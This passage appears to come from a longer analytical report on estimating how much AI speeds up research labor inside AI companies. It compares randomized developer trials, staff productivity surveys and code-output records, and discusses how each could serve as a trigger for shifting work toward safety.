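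*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two similar trials. At Google, 96 developers did a realistic task in C++, and those with AI took 21% less time, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved programming exercises in 42.3% less time with Copilot. These are speedups of about 1.27x and 1.73x.

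In all three trials, the experimenters set the task. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work. It also probably resembles a lot of code that the models saw in training. The developers who wrote it also had no existing codebase to be familiar with.

A much larger experiment covered 4,867 developers doing ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another Fortune 100 company. Those with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated in junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. But the experiment measured tasks by counting finished pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and their size wasn't fixed beforehand. If Copilot led developers to submit smaller pull requests, the count would rise with no gain in productivity.

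Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, suggest that most of the disagreement comes from the kind of code involved. They conjecture that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, but say that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. The conjecture fits METR's first trial and the ones before it. If it is right, a lab's speedup would depend on how its work divides between short-lived experiments, which are mostly new code, and the large shared systems that train its models.

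Time saved by writing code with AI could be lost later if that code takes longer to maintain. Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some extended a web application with AI and some without, and then new participants, working without AI, added to randomly assigned versions of the code. Their completion times did not differ significantly between code written with AI help and code written without it. In the first phase, the participants who used AI had finished in 30.7% less time at the median, but they weren't randomly assigned to use it, so this could partly reflect differences between the two groups. The study dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common.

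### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving from chat assistants to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and younger than those in the first trial. METR again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task, but this time paid them $50 an hour.

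The table gives the results of both trials and the developers' beliefs in the first. METR reports the follow-up results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", meaning that tasks took 18% and 4% less time.

| | Change in time | Speedup | Interval for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 24% less | 1.32x | |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
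| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 4% less | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both of the later intervals include 1x, so neither group clearly got faster. The returning developers did better than the new ones, even though the new ones had more of the young projects where Michels and colleagues would expect AI to help most. Ten people are too few to be strong evidence against the conjecture.

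METR thinks the real speedup is probably higher than these figures, and calls its own data an unreliable signal. The main reason is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore lacks the developers who expect AI to help most, and many of the tasks on which the remaining developers expect it to help most.

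The other problems also make the speedup hard to read:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the work that remains in the control group looks quicker than it should.
- Agents let people work on several things at once. Someone who supervises two agents for two hours and finishes two tasks might report two hours for each, although each task took up only one hour of the day.
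- Some developers said that they wrote more tests or documentation, or code of different quality, depending on whether they had AI. Comparing times then misses part of the effect.

The cut in pay complicates comparisons with the first trial. At a third of the old rate, developers had less reason to work without AI, so the lower pay explains some of the missing tasks. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the larger cause, but it can't separate the two effects because it changed the pay at the same time.

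### Missing tasks matter more than noise

A confidence interval describes how far luck could have moved a result. It doesn't cover tasks that never entered the trial, and these can move the result much further. Suppose a fraction f of developers' work never enters, either because people refuse to take part or because they hold tasks back, and AI makes that work m times faster. Measure all work by the hours it would take by hand. The work in the trial takes 4% less time with AI, as for METR's new developers, so the speedup on all the work is

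1 / [(1 − f) × 0.96 + f / m]

The table applies this to two values of m. The 10x column uses the developer's example of a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20.

| Share of work missing from the trial | AI makes it 3x faster | AI makes it 10x faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11x | 1.14x |
| 20% | 1.20x | 1.27x |
| 40% | 1.41x | 1.62x |
| 60% | 1.71x | 2.25x |

In every one of these cases, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.04x, with an interval that ends at 1.18x. If a fifth of the work is missing, the true speedup is already above that interval. METR says the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, so the upper rows are more likely for 2025. But the true speedup could grow from the first row to the last, passing the 2x at which Davidson wants a lab to pause, without changing the trial's result.

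A bigger trial would not help with this. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the interval but leave it centered on the same wrong number. Noise is also a fairly small problem at the levels where people have proposed triggers. The first trial's interval extends about 17% either side of its estimate. If a trial of the same size and noisiness found 3x, the interval would run from about 2.6x to 3.5x, which is narrow enough to tell 3x from 2x. The first trial took only about 500 hours of developers' time.

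It is less certain that the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. METR's argument relies on developers' expectations, and its first trial showed that those can be badly wrong. After that trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort, so developers who refuse to work without it may want easier work as much as faster work. Still, the bias runs the way METR thinks as long as developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with. Someone who expects to save 18 hours on a task probably saves more than someone who expects to save ten minutes.

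Some of the withheld tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, which nobody would bother to do without AI. Counting those in full would push the figure above the labor speedup, and METR doesn't know how many of them there were.

### A trial on research work

Software development is only part of AI research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports a small trial of a task closer to research, rerunning the code behind published papers to see whether it reproduces a stated result. The trial used 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Five people each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each.

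The sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. That is probably an underestimate, since five of the 25 sessions by hand hit the three-hour limit and none of those with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the person started it.

This study has clear limits. The five participants were all co-authors of the study, they knew which condition they were in, and there were no verified answers to check the results against. Rerunning someone else's code is also a narrow task with a clear finish, and a large part of it is setting up software, a kind of chore that agents are good at.

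Nadgir and colleagues measured how long each session lasted, which is a fair measure of speed when a person works throughout. But in the 19 sessions that the agent did alone, the person was free to do something else, so the saving in human time could be far more than 2.11x. How much more depends on what the person did in the meantime. As agents take over whole tasks, time per task becomes a poor measure of labor speedup, even in a perfectly run trial.

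None of the trials described here tested an AI company's researchers on their own research. Google's trial comes closest, but its developers did a programming task set by the experimenters. As of September 10, 2026, METR's list of publications includes no developer trial after its February report. As far as the public record shows, nobody has run the kind of trial that a trigger based on labor speedup inside a lab would need.

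### Designs that might keep a control group

METR lists several ways to replace its task-level trial. Three keep randomization, while others, such as surveys and records of AI use, do not.

The first is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly at higher pay. People who would refuse to give up AI on half their work for months might agree to it for a week. An AI company could go further than METR by asking its staff to take part as a normal duty and drawing tasks from its own lists, so that nobody can withhold tasks. If about 500 hours of work is enough, the time needed isn't a serious obstacle either.

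But these trials reduce a team's output more as AI gets better. If a team works 3x faster with AI, a task that takes an hour with AI takes three hours by hand. Doing one task each way then takes four hours instead of two, so the team's output halves for as long as the trial lasts. The loss would be only about 9% at a speedup of 1.2x, but more than 80% at 10x. A lab can accept this loss for small tasks. But at 10x, a project that takes two weeks with AI would take 20 weeks by hand, which no lab would do just to measure the speedup. Labs would therefore tend to run trials on short tasks, though much of what they need to know is how AI changes long ones.

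People may also forget how to work without AI. Becker and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about apparent speedups among experienced users, since the control condition would then measure people who are out of practice. A lab should include this effect if it wants to know what it would lose if its agents stopped working tomorrow, but not if it wants to know how much faster it is than if AI had never arrived.

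In the second design, experimenters choose the tasks, as Peng et al. and Nadgir et al. did. Developers can't avoid tasks that are painful to do by hand, and a lab could give similar tasks to new people each time it trains a model, producing the series of comparable numbers a trigger needs. But the result would apply only to the chosen tasks. If the lab used the same kind of tasks for years, the speedup on those old tasks would tend to understate the labor speedup. Time limits add to the understatement, as the three-hour limit did for Nadgir et al. Models might also see the tasks in training, which would inflate the measured speedup.

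The third design randomizes people instead of tasks, so each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks. It also handles people who run several agents at once, because the lab can compare what each person got done in a month rather than the time per task. METR expects more refusals under this design, since half the participants would have no AI at all. It also needs many more people, because some developers are much faster than others regardless of AI, and a task-level trial accounts for this by comparing each person's tasks with and without AI. The experiment at Microsoft, Accenture and the third company worked this way and had thousands of developers. A lab with a few hundred researchers would get a much less precise estimate. It would also need a way to value a month of research, and if it counted pull requests, it would have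 the problem that METR designed its trial to avoid.

A lab could avoid much of the trouble by comparing a new model with the previous one instead of with no AI. Davidson's test, which gives a few employees early access, is similar. Staff would mind this far less because the control group would keep its existing tools. To get the total speedup, the lab would multiply the gains from each generation, so three successive gains of 1.3x would come to about 2.2x. Errors would multiply too. If each gain were really 1.2x, the total would be 1.7x, and a lab that pauses at 2x would do so too early. The lab would also need a comparison with no AI to start from. The best available are METR's two trials, which put the speedup at 0.84x in early 2025 and probably somewhere above 1x later that year.

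Most of the known biases in METR's later trial push the estimate down. If a lab ran a similar trial and measured a 3x speedup despite missing tasks and abandoned controls, it would therefore have good reason to shift AI labor to safety. A measured speedup of 1.2x would be only weak evidence that it was safe to wait.

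## Asking staff: surveys and the gap between felt and measured gains

Nobody has published a randomized trial of an AI company's researchers doing their own research, so the best-known figures for speedup inside a lab come from staff surveys. A survey is cheap and can cover everything a researcher does, including the parts that aren't coding. A company can also survey staff about a model that nobody outside has used. This is important for a trigger because the lab needs to know the speedup before it releases the model, or even if it never does. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview, Greenblatt calls careful polling of employees and managers one of the best current ways to estimate the labor speedup from unreleased models.

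By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to show that a model couldn't yet do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic therefore based its judgment of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Anthropic's surveys from August 2025 to April 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude. On average, they said they used it in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They said these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

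Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this survey. About half the answers came from people who responded to posts on the company's internal chat. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also weren't anonymous. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for their name, which gives them some reason not to play down their company's main product. The 2024 figures rely on memory, and people could only report their earlier use of AI in bands 20 points wide.

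The next surveys were much smaller and accompanied new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a survey that focused on heavy users and, according to METR, had fewer than 20 respondents. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The 16 respondents estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Without the 700% answer, the mean would be about 115%.

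In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic mainly wanted to find out whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as very low estimates of their own productivity gain, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic then reported 0 of 16. The correction may well be right, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had called it unlikely, some of whom might have moved the other way.

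For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI. METR describes this as a poll of 130 people on Slack. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
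| August 2025 (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) | 132 engineers and researchers | mean 1.5x |
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 16 technical staff from varied roles | mean 2.5x, median 2x |
| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | about 130 technical staff | geometric mean about 4x |

The reported speedup rose from 1.5x to 4x in eight months, but Anthropic changed both the group of respondents and the type of average during that time. The change of average makes the rise look smaller, since the geometric mean of the Opus 4.6 answers must be below 2.5x. The effect of changing the respondents is harder to tell. A lab that wanted to use a survey as a trigger would need to ask a similar group the same question every time, and Anthropic hasn't published a series like that.

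The 4x figure also fits poorly with other judgments of the same model. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't follow up this time. It later published an extended survey about Mythos with the system card for Opus 4.7. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents still didn't expect a full replacement, though they gave the model almost even odds of managing ambiguous week-long tasks. Greenblatt thinks that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the labor speedup closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

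### METR's survey of 349 people

METR tried to ask the question better in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers of companies or teams. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

One question asked about speed, and its median answer was 3x. The other three asked about value, which respondents could judge by what they, their team or their leadership would find worthwhile:

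- how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The first and third questions are nearly the same. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value. METR was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, so wording alone could decide whether a lab with a 2x trigger has reached it.

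METR also asked respondents to estimate their gain at different dates. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is close to the 1.25x that the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, which suggests that people remember fairly well how helpful AI felt in early 2025. The match doesn't show that AI helped that much, because the developers in that trial were slower with AI.

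These numbers come from an unusual group. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's professional networks and X. Only about 2% of those it emailed replied, although the rate was far higher among METR staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. People who finish a long survey about AI at work may have thought about the subject more than most, or just have stronger opinions.

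METR gave each respondent points for answers that conflicted or couldn't be true, and removed the ten respondents with the most points. Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Most of METR's main results don't depend on how strictly it filters respondents, but the median speed gain does.

METR's check of the highest answers is more worrying. It looked in detail at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It found public work done with AI by two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what agents could do didn't match its own impression. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as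 more value. It couldn't judge the other two. The check therefore supported none of the seven people's value estimates, although it covered only extreme cases and can't show how wrong a typical answer of 2x is.

METR's employees reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. METR offers several explanations, including that its employees do different work from other respondents and that they give too much weight to its earlier finding that developers overrate AI. METR weakly favors the view that knowing about this finding made the employees' estimates more accurate.

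METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. That is roughly consistent with believing that AI makes them much more valuable. METR treats it as weak evidence, partly because an employer captures most of the value an employee adds and because some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage.

### Why people overrate the gain

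The best evidence about the causes of the gap comes from METR's 2025 trial, because it recorded both how long tasks took and how much developers thought AI had helped. Its results rule out some initially plausible explanations.

Extra tasks of little value are the best-documented reason why surveys overstate the labor speedup. Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of this Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of everything they did, wouldn't have been done otherwise. If Claude did this extra work about four times as fast as a person would, and helped with nothing else, the average speedup would be 1.5x, the figure that the staff reported. This is an extreme case, and the extra work included valuable things like scaling up projects and exploratory experiments as well as interactive dashboards. Still, a reported gain of 50% is compatible with quite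 a small gain in value.

Extra tasks can't explain why developers in the trial were wrong, though. They had listed their tasks before the coin flip, and METR asked them about the time those tasks took, so they couldn't add extra work to the comparison. A lab that changed its survey to cover only value would still have to deal with whatever caused that error.

The developers' own records of how long each task took gave almost the same slowdown as the screen recordings, so they can't have left out much of the time they spent waiting for the AI. But they might still have forgotten that waiting when METR asked for an overall impression, since a person who looks at their phone while an agent works might not think of those minutes as part of the task. That could help explain the gap between felt and measured speed. Agents now run for much longer than the tools in that trial did, so people could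 be overlooking more waiting today.

The developers in METR's trial got the direction of AI's effect wrong even though they did 110 of their 246 tasks without AI during the same months. Recent experience of working without AI is therefore not enough to make people's estimates accurate. Forgetting what that work is like, another common explanation for the gap, may make estimates even less accurate, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no group that worked only with AI.

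Another possible explanation is that people judge time by effort, so an hour of supervising an agent could easily feel shorter than an hour of tedious coding. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI felt easier, and respondents to Anthropic's survey said that, on average, 44% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. This explanation fits the trial well, but the evidence for it is indirect.

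Expectations may matter more than any of these. In the trial, months of doing tasks both ways barely changed the developers' estimate of how much time AI saved them. They seem to have mostly kept their initial belief. Something similar may have happened when Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview. In the first weeks, employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it only investigated positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people had underrated.

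### Does the 2025 gap still apply?

In METR's trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The main argument that this gap has shrunk is that people now know better when to use AI. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own staff, who said they tended not to give Claude the kinds of work on which AI had slowed METR's developers down. One employee wouldn't use it for a task that would take less than ten minutes. If people avoid the tasks where AI slows them down, there are fewer slowdowns for them to overlook.

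Models have also improved a lot, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by late 2025 than its follow-up trial measured. That is a reason to expect a higher true speedup, but it is little evidence that people can estimate the speedup accurately. Someone who works 1.5x as fast with AI can believe they work 3x as fast, just as someone whom AI slows down can believe it speeds them up. Anthropic's argument about delegation has the same limitation, because it also relies on what employees say they do, and the question is whether employees are accurate about how AI affects their work.

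METR says that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments. Most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so some of the difference is probably due to real improvement in AI. When METR published its 2026 survey report, it knew of only one study that had measured belief and actual performance on the same people with the same metric, its own trial with 16 developers. That isn't enough evidence to say whether the gap between belief and performance has grown, shrunk or stayed the same, so it shouldn't be assumed to stay at 40 points.

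### A fixed discount doesn't work

A lab might still be tempted to correct its survey by the size of the 2025 gap. The difficulty is that there are several ways to express the gap, and they agree only at the point where METR measured it. The developers believed their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when the real figure was 1.19. As speedups, these are 1.25x and 0.84x. A lab could correct a survey answer in any of these ways:

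- add 0.39 to the fraction of the old time that people say their work now takes;
- divide the reported speedup by 1.49;
- subtract 0.41 from the reported speedup.

Each of them turns the developers' 1.25x into 0.84x. The table shows what they do to larger answers.

| Survey answer | Add 0.39 to the time | Divide by 1.49 | Subtract 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.95x | 1.0x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
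| 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x | 3.6x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 6.7x | 9.6x |

The methods give similar answers for a reported speedup of 1.5x, but for the 4x from the Mythos poll, the answers range from 1.6x to 3.6x. With the first method, subtracting 40 points, the corrected figure would stay under 2.6x even if staff reported an infinite speedup, so a trigger set at 3x could never go off. That alone is reason to reject it for this purpose, though it is probably the correction most people would think of first.

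Dividing seems the most sensible of the three. METR considers it plausible that respondents' errors are proportional to the size of the gain, in which case the same ratio would apply at every level. The ratio is uncertain, however. Using the ends of the trial's confidence interval instead of the central estimate gives a Mythos figure of 2.3x to 3.1x.

This still leaves out the difference between speed and value. The discount corrects for misjudging time on a fixed list of tasks, but METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think about their current tasks, including ones they took on because of AI. In METR's survey, the median speed gain was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value gains. Dividing the 2.7x by that ratio as well gives a labor speedup of about 1.3x to 1.8x. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x falls in the middle, which is mildly reassuring, but it could easily be a coincidence given so many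 loose assumptions.

On the same assumptions, a lab with a trigger at a 3x labor speedup would wait until its staff reported about 7x to 10x. If people have become more accurate since 2025, the lab would act far too late. Without any correction, it would have acted in response to the Mythos poll, perhaps several model generations too early. The timing therefore depends more on the choice of correction than on the survey results.

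Respondents can also lower their own estimates to correct for overestimation. If METR's employees did so because they knew about the 2025 trial, a lab that divided their answers by 1.49 would correct for the same error twice. The trial is well known among people who work on AI, so some of Anthropic's respondents had probably adjusted their answers too, by an unknown amount. A trigger would also give researchers a reason to report low speedups if they knew that a high average would move computing power away from their projects.

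A lab could measure its own discount for survey answers instead of borrowing one. It would survey a group of staff and, in the same weeks, run a small randomized trial on some of their tasks. Repeating this with each major model would show whether the ratio between reported and measured speedup stays stable. If it did, the lab could rely on surveys alone between trials. Even if it didn't, the two results would give a plausible range, such as 1.5x to 4x if the trial found 1.5x and staff reported 4x, because surveys probably overstate the speedup and METR's later trial probably understated it.

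### Better questions and better people to ask

METR most confidently recommends that AI companies carefully define the quantity they are asking about, and ask about value instead of speed. It thinks its value questions would be considerably more informative than the speed questions companies have used so far. It also wants companies to survey enough people, and to keep the questionnaire short, since many of its own participants complained of fatigue.

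METR also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity inside the company, how much more value employees produce. METR expects they might give more grounded answers because they are closer to decisions about which AI tools are worth paying for, but there is little evidence for this yet. In the 2025 trial, the economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result were further off than the developers, so distance from the work doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. However, those experts had never seen the developers' output, while a manager who has watched a team for years would know whether its projects now finish sooner. The survey should probably include managers as well as staff.

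Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests another easy improvement, talking to respondents about their answers. METR likewise thinks people might give smaller estimates if they thought about the question for longer. The lab would have to question people who gave low answers as well as those who gave high ones, or the conversations would only push the average down.

METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents forecast a 2.5x gain for March 2027, and asking them again then would show whether their later reports match their forecasts. This would test consistency more than accuracy, since people could be wrong in the same way both times.

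METR's most demanding idea is to make the question about giving up AI for a month more than hypothetical. A company would take away some respondents' access, with a probability announced in advance, so that everyone had a reason to answer carefully. METR would also ask employers how much they would need to be paid to accept the loss, because employers receive most of the value. The employees who lost access would work without AI for a month, and the company could compare what they got done with what they had predicted.

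## Reading the speedup from code and other work records

Trials and surveys require extra work from staff, and some staff refuse or answer carelessly. But a lab already keeps detailed records of its work. Its code repository shows who added what and when, and it goes back to before coding agents existed, so the lab has a baseline without running an experiment. Logs show what the agents did, and chat messages and project documents show who led each piece of work. A lab could calculate the same figure from these records every month with little effort, which would suit a trigger well.

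Code and other work records mostly measure activity. They show how much code people wrote with AI, but not how valuable it was or what the same people would have achieved without AI. Any speedup figure based on these records therefore depends on assumptions about both.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Anthropic, which reported that its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. Kwa puts the increase at 2.5x for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8x for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so nobody had an obvious reason to inflate the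 count.

### From 8x the code to 2.8x the output

In his July 2026 note, Kwa tries to work out the labor speedup behind the 8x. He divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula that Greenblatt used for labor and compute:

output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so only the first term changes, and the labor speedup is 8^b. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the speedup is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The same formula gives Ana's labor speedup in the earlier example. Her code output rose fivefold, so her labor speedup was the square root of 5, or 2.24x.

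Kwa sets b to one half because that is roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, but he says he is very unsure of it. For a lab with 8x the code, the speedup is 1.9x if b is 0.3 and 4.3x if b is 0.7. The lab would have passed a 2x trigger if its researchers spent more than a third of their time coding in 2024, and a 3x trigger if they spent more than about 53%. If it didn't track their time that year, it would have to reconstruct b from memory.

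The formula also assumes a particular answer to how well code can stand in for other work (σ = 1). For labor and compute, changing σ could make a 2x trigger impossible to reach. Here it hardly matters, as Kwa's calculations show:

| σ between code and other work | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent on code | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (extra code adds little alone) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
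| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without more ideas, researchers will spend less time coding as AI improves. An 8x increase in code would then require AI to have made each hour of coding extremely productive, and the hours saved would have gone into other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce 8x the code. The total gain is about the same in both cases.

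This is partly luck. Kwa explains that the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output has risen by about 7.4x, which is close to 8x. The estimate would become much less certain if code output kept growing. At 30x the code, his equations give a labor speedup of 3.5x if σ is 0.5 and 8.5x if σ is 2. A lab that relied on merged code would therefore know less about its speedup as it reached the levels where it might need to act.

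Records of how researchers divide their time would make merged code a much better measure of speedup. Kwa points out that if researchers still spend about the same share of their time on code as they did before AI, σ must be close to 1, and a higher or lower share would show whether it is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues already recommend that AI companies keep such records, mainly to see how automation affects oversight.

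### What the extra code contains

So far the calculation has treated a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. Kwa partly relaxes this assumption, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes matter a lot. When he assumes a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and the code they added was 1.22x to 2.57x as long when AI was allowed. Kwa's central figure, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83x. If Anthropic's code is longer by that factor, the company's real output rose about 4.4x, and the labor speedup is 2.1x by the simple formula or 1.84x to 2.08x after adjusting for high-stakes code.

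Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5x, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x probably has another cause. He acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Other extra work is clearly useful but hard to value. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic had put the work off, so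 the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time, but a count of merged code includes them in full.

The formula partly allows for this, because each additional piece of code adds less value than the one before. But it assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. They may also write it because working with an agent is fun, which raises the code count without getting more research done. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI speeds people up more.

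The number of contributors can also distort the figure. Anthropic divides its code by the number of active contributors, the people who merged something in the past twelve months. The average would have risen without anyone working faster if occasional coders had stopped coding, and it would probably have fallen if salespeople had started. Kwa thinks a change large enough to matter is unlikely.

He also notes that 8x is a mean, although Anthropic attributes it to the "typical engineer". If a tenth of contributors write 50x as much code as before and everyone else writes 3.3x as much, the mean is still 8x. But the formula gives the first group a labor speedup of about 7.1x and the others about 1.8x, for an average of 2.35x instead of the 2.83x it gives when applied to the mean. A lab can easily check this by applying the formula to each person before averaging.

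Kwa concludes that the labor speedup from coding agents alone is probably above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. He thinks a speedup below 2x would require one or more of these problems to have very large effects and AI to help little outside coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3x faster, his 2.83x figure would become 3.22x.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's 2025 trial, finds a 2x speedup plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5x wordier and that, after adjusting for that, about half of what remains might have very little value. Anthropic's real increase would then be closer to 2.5x. The table applies Kwa's simple formula to each of these cases.

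| Real increase in code | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x (every line counts fully) | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.3x |
| 4.4x (code is 1.83x wordier) | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| 2.5x (Rush's example) | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

The same 8x is therefore compatible with a speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 4.3x, and the middle of the table is closer to 2x than to 3x. Rush seems right that the count alone can't establish the speedup, but Anthropic could narrow the range considerably with data that only it has. For example, it could have engineers judge the value of a sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 without telling them which year each change came from.

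### Pull requests against results

Researchers outside the AI labs have studied similar increases in more detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

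Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is 1.46x at April 2026 levels of use. They are fairly confident that AI raised output but less confident about the amount. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI, which leaves out much of the later growth, ranged from about 1.14x to 1.42x depending on the statistical method.

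The comparison was possible because developers started using AI at different times and 113 of the 564 in the main sample never did. An AI lab where nearly everyone has used agents for a year or more has no such comparison group, so it would have only the raw ratio. At the company studied, the raw ratio was more than 40% above the main estimate.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence of real work, but point out that none of it measures how much the added code accomplishes.

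Merged pull requests also received less human review as the study went on. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up much of the difference. The company undid merged changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, although He and colleagues say this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. AI labs face the same pressure to relax review, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck there. When a lab relaxes review to keep up, more code gets merged, and in the record this looks the same as faster work.

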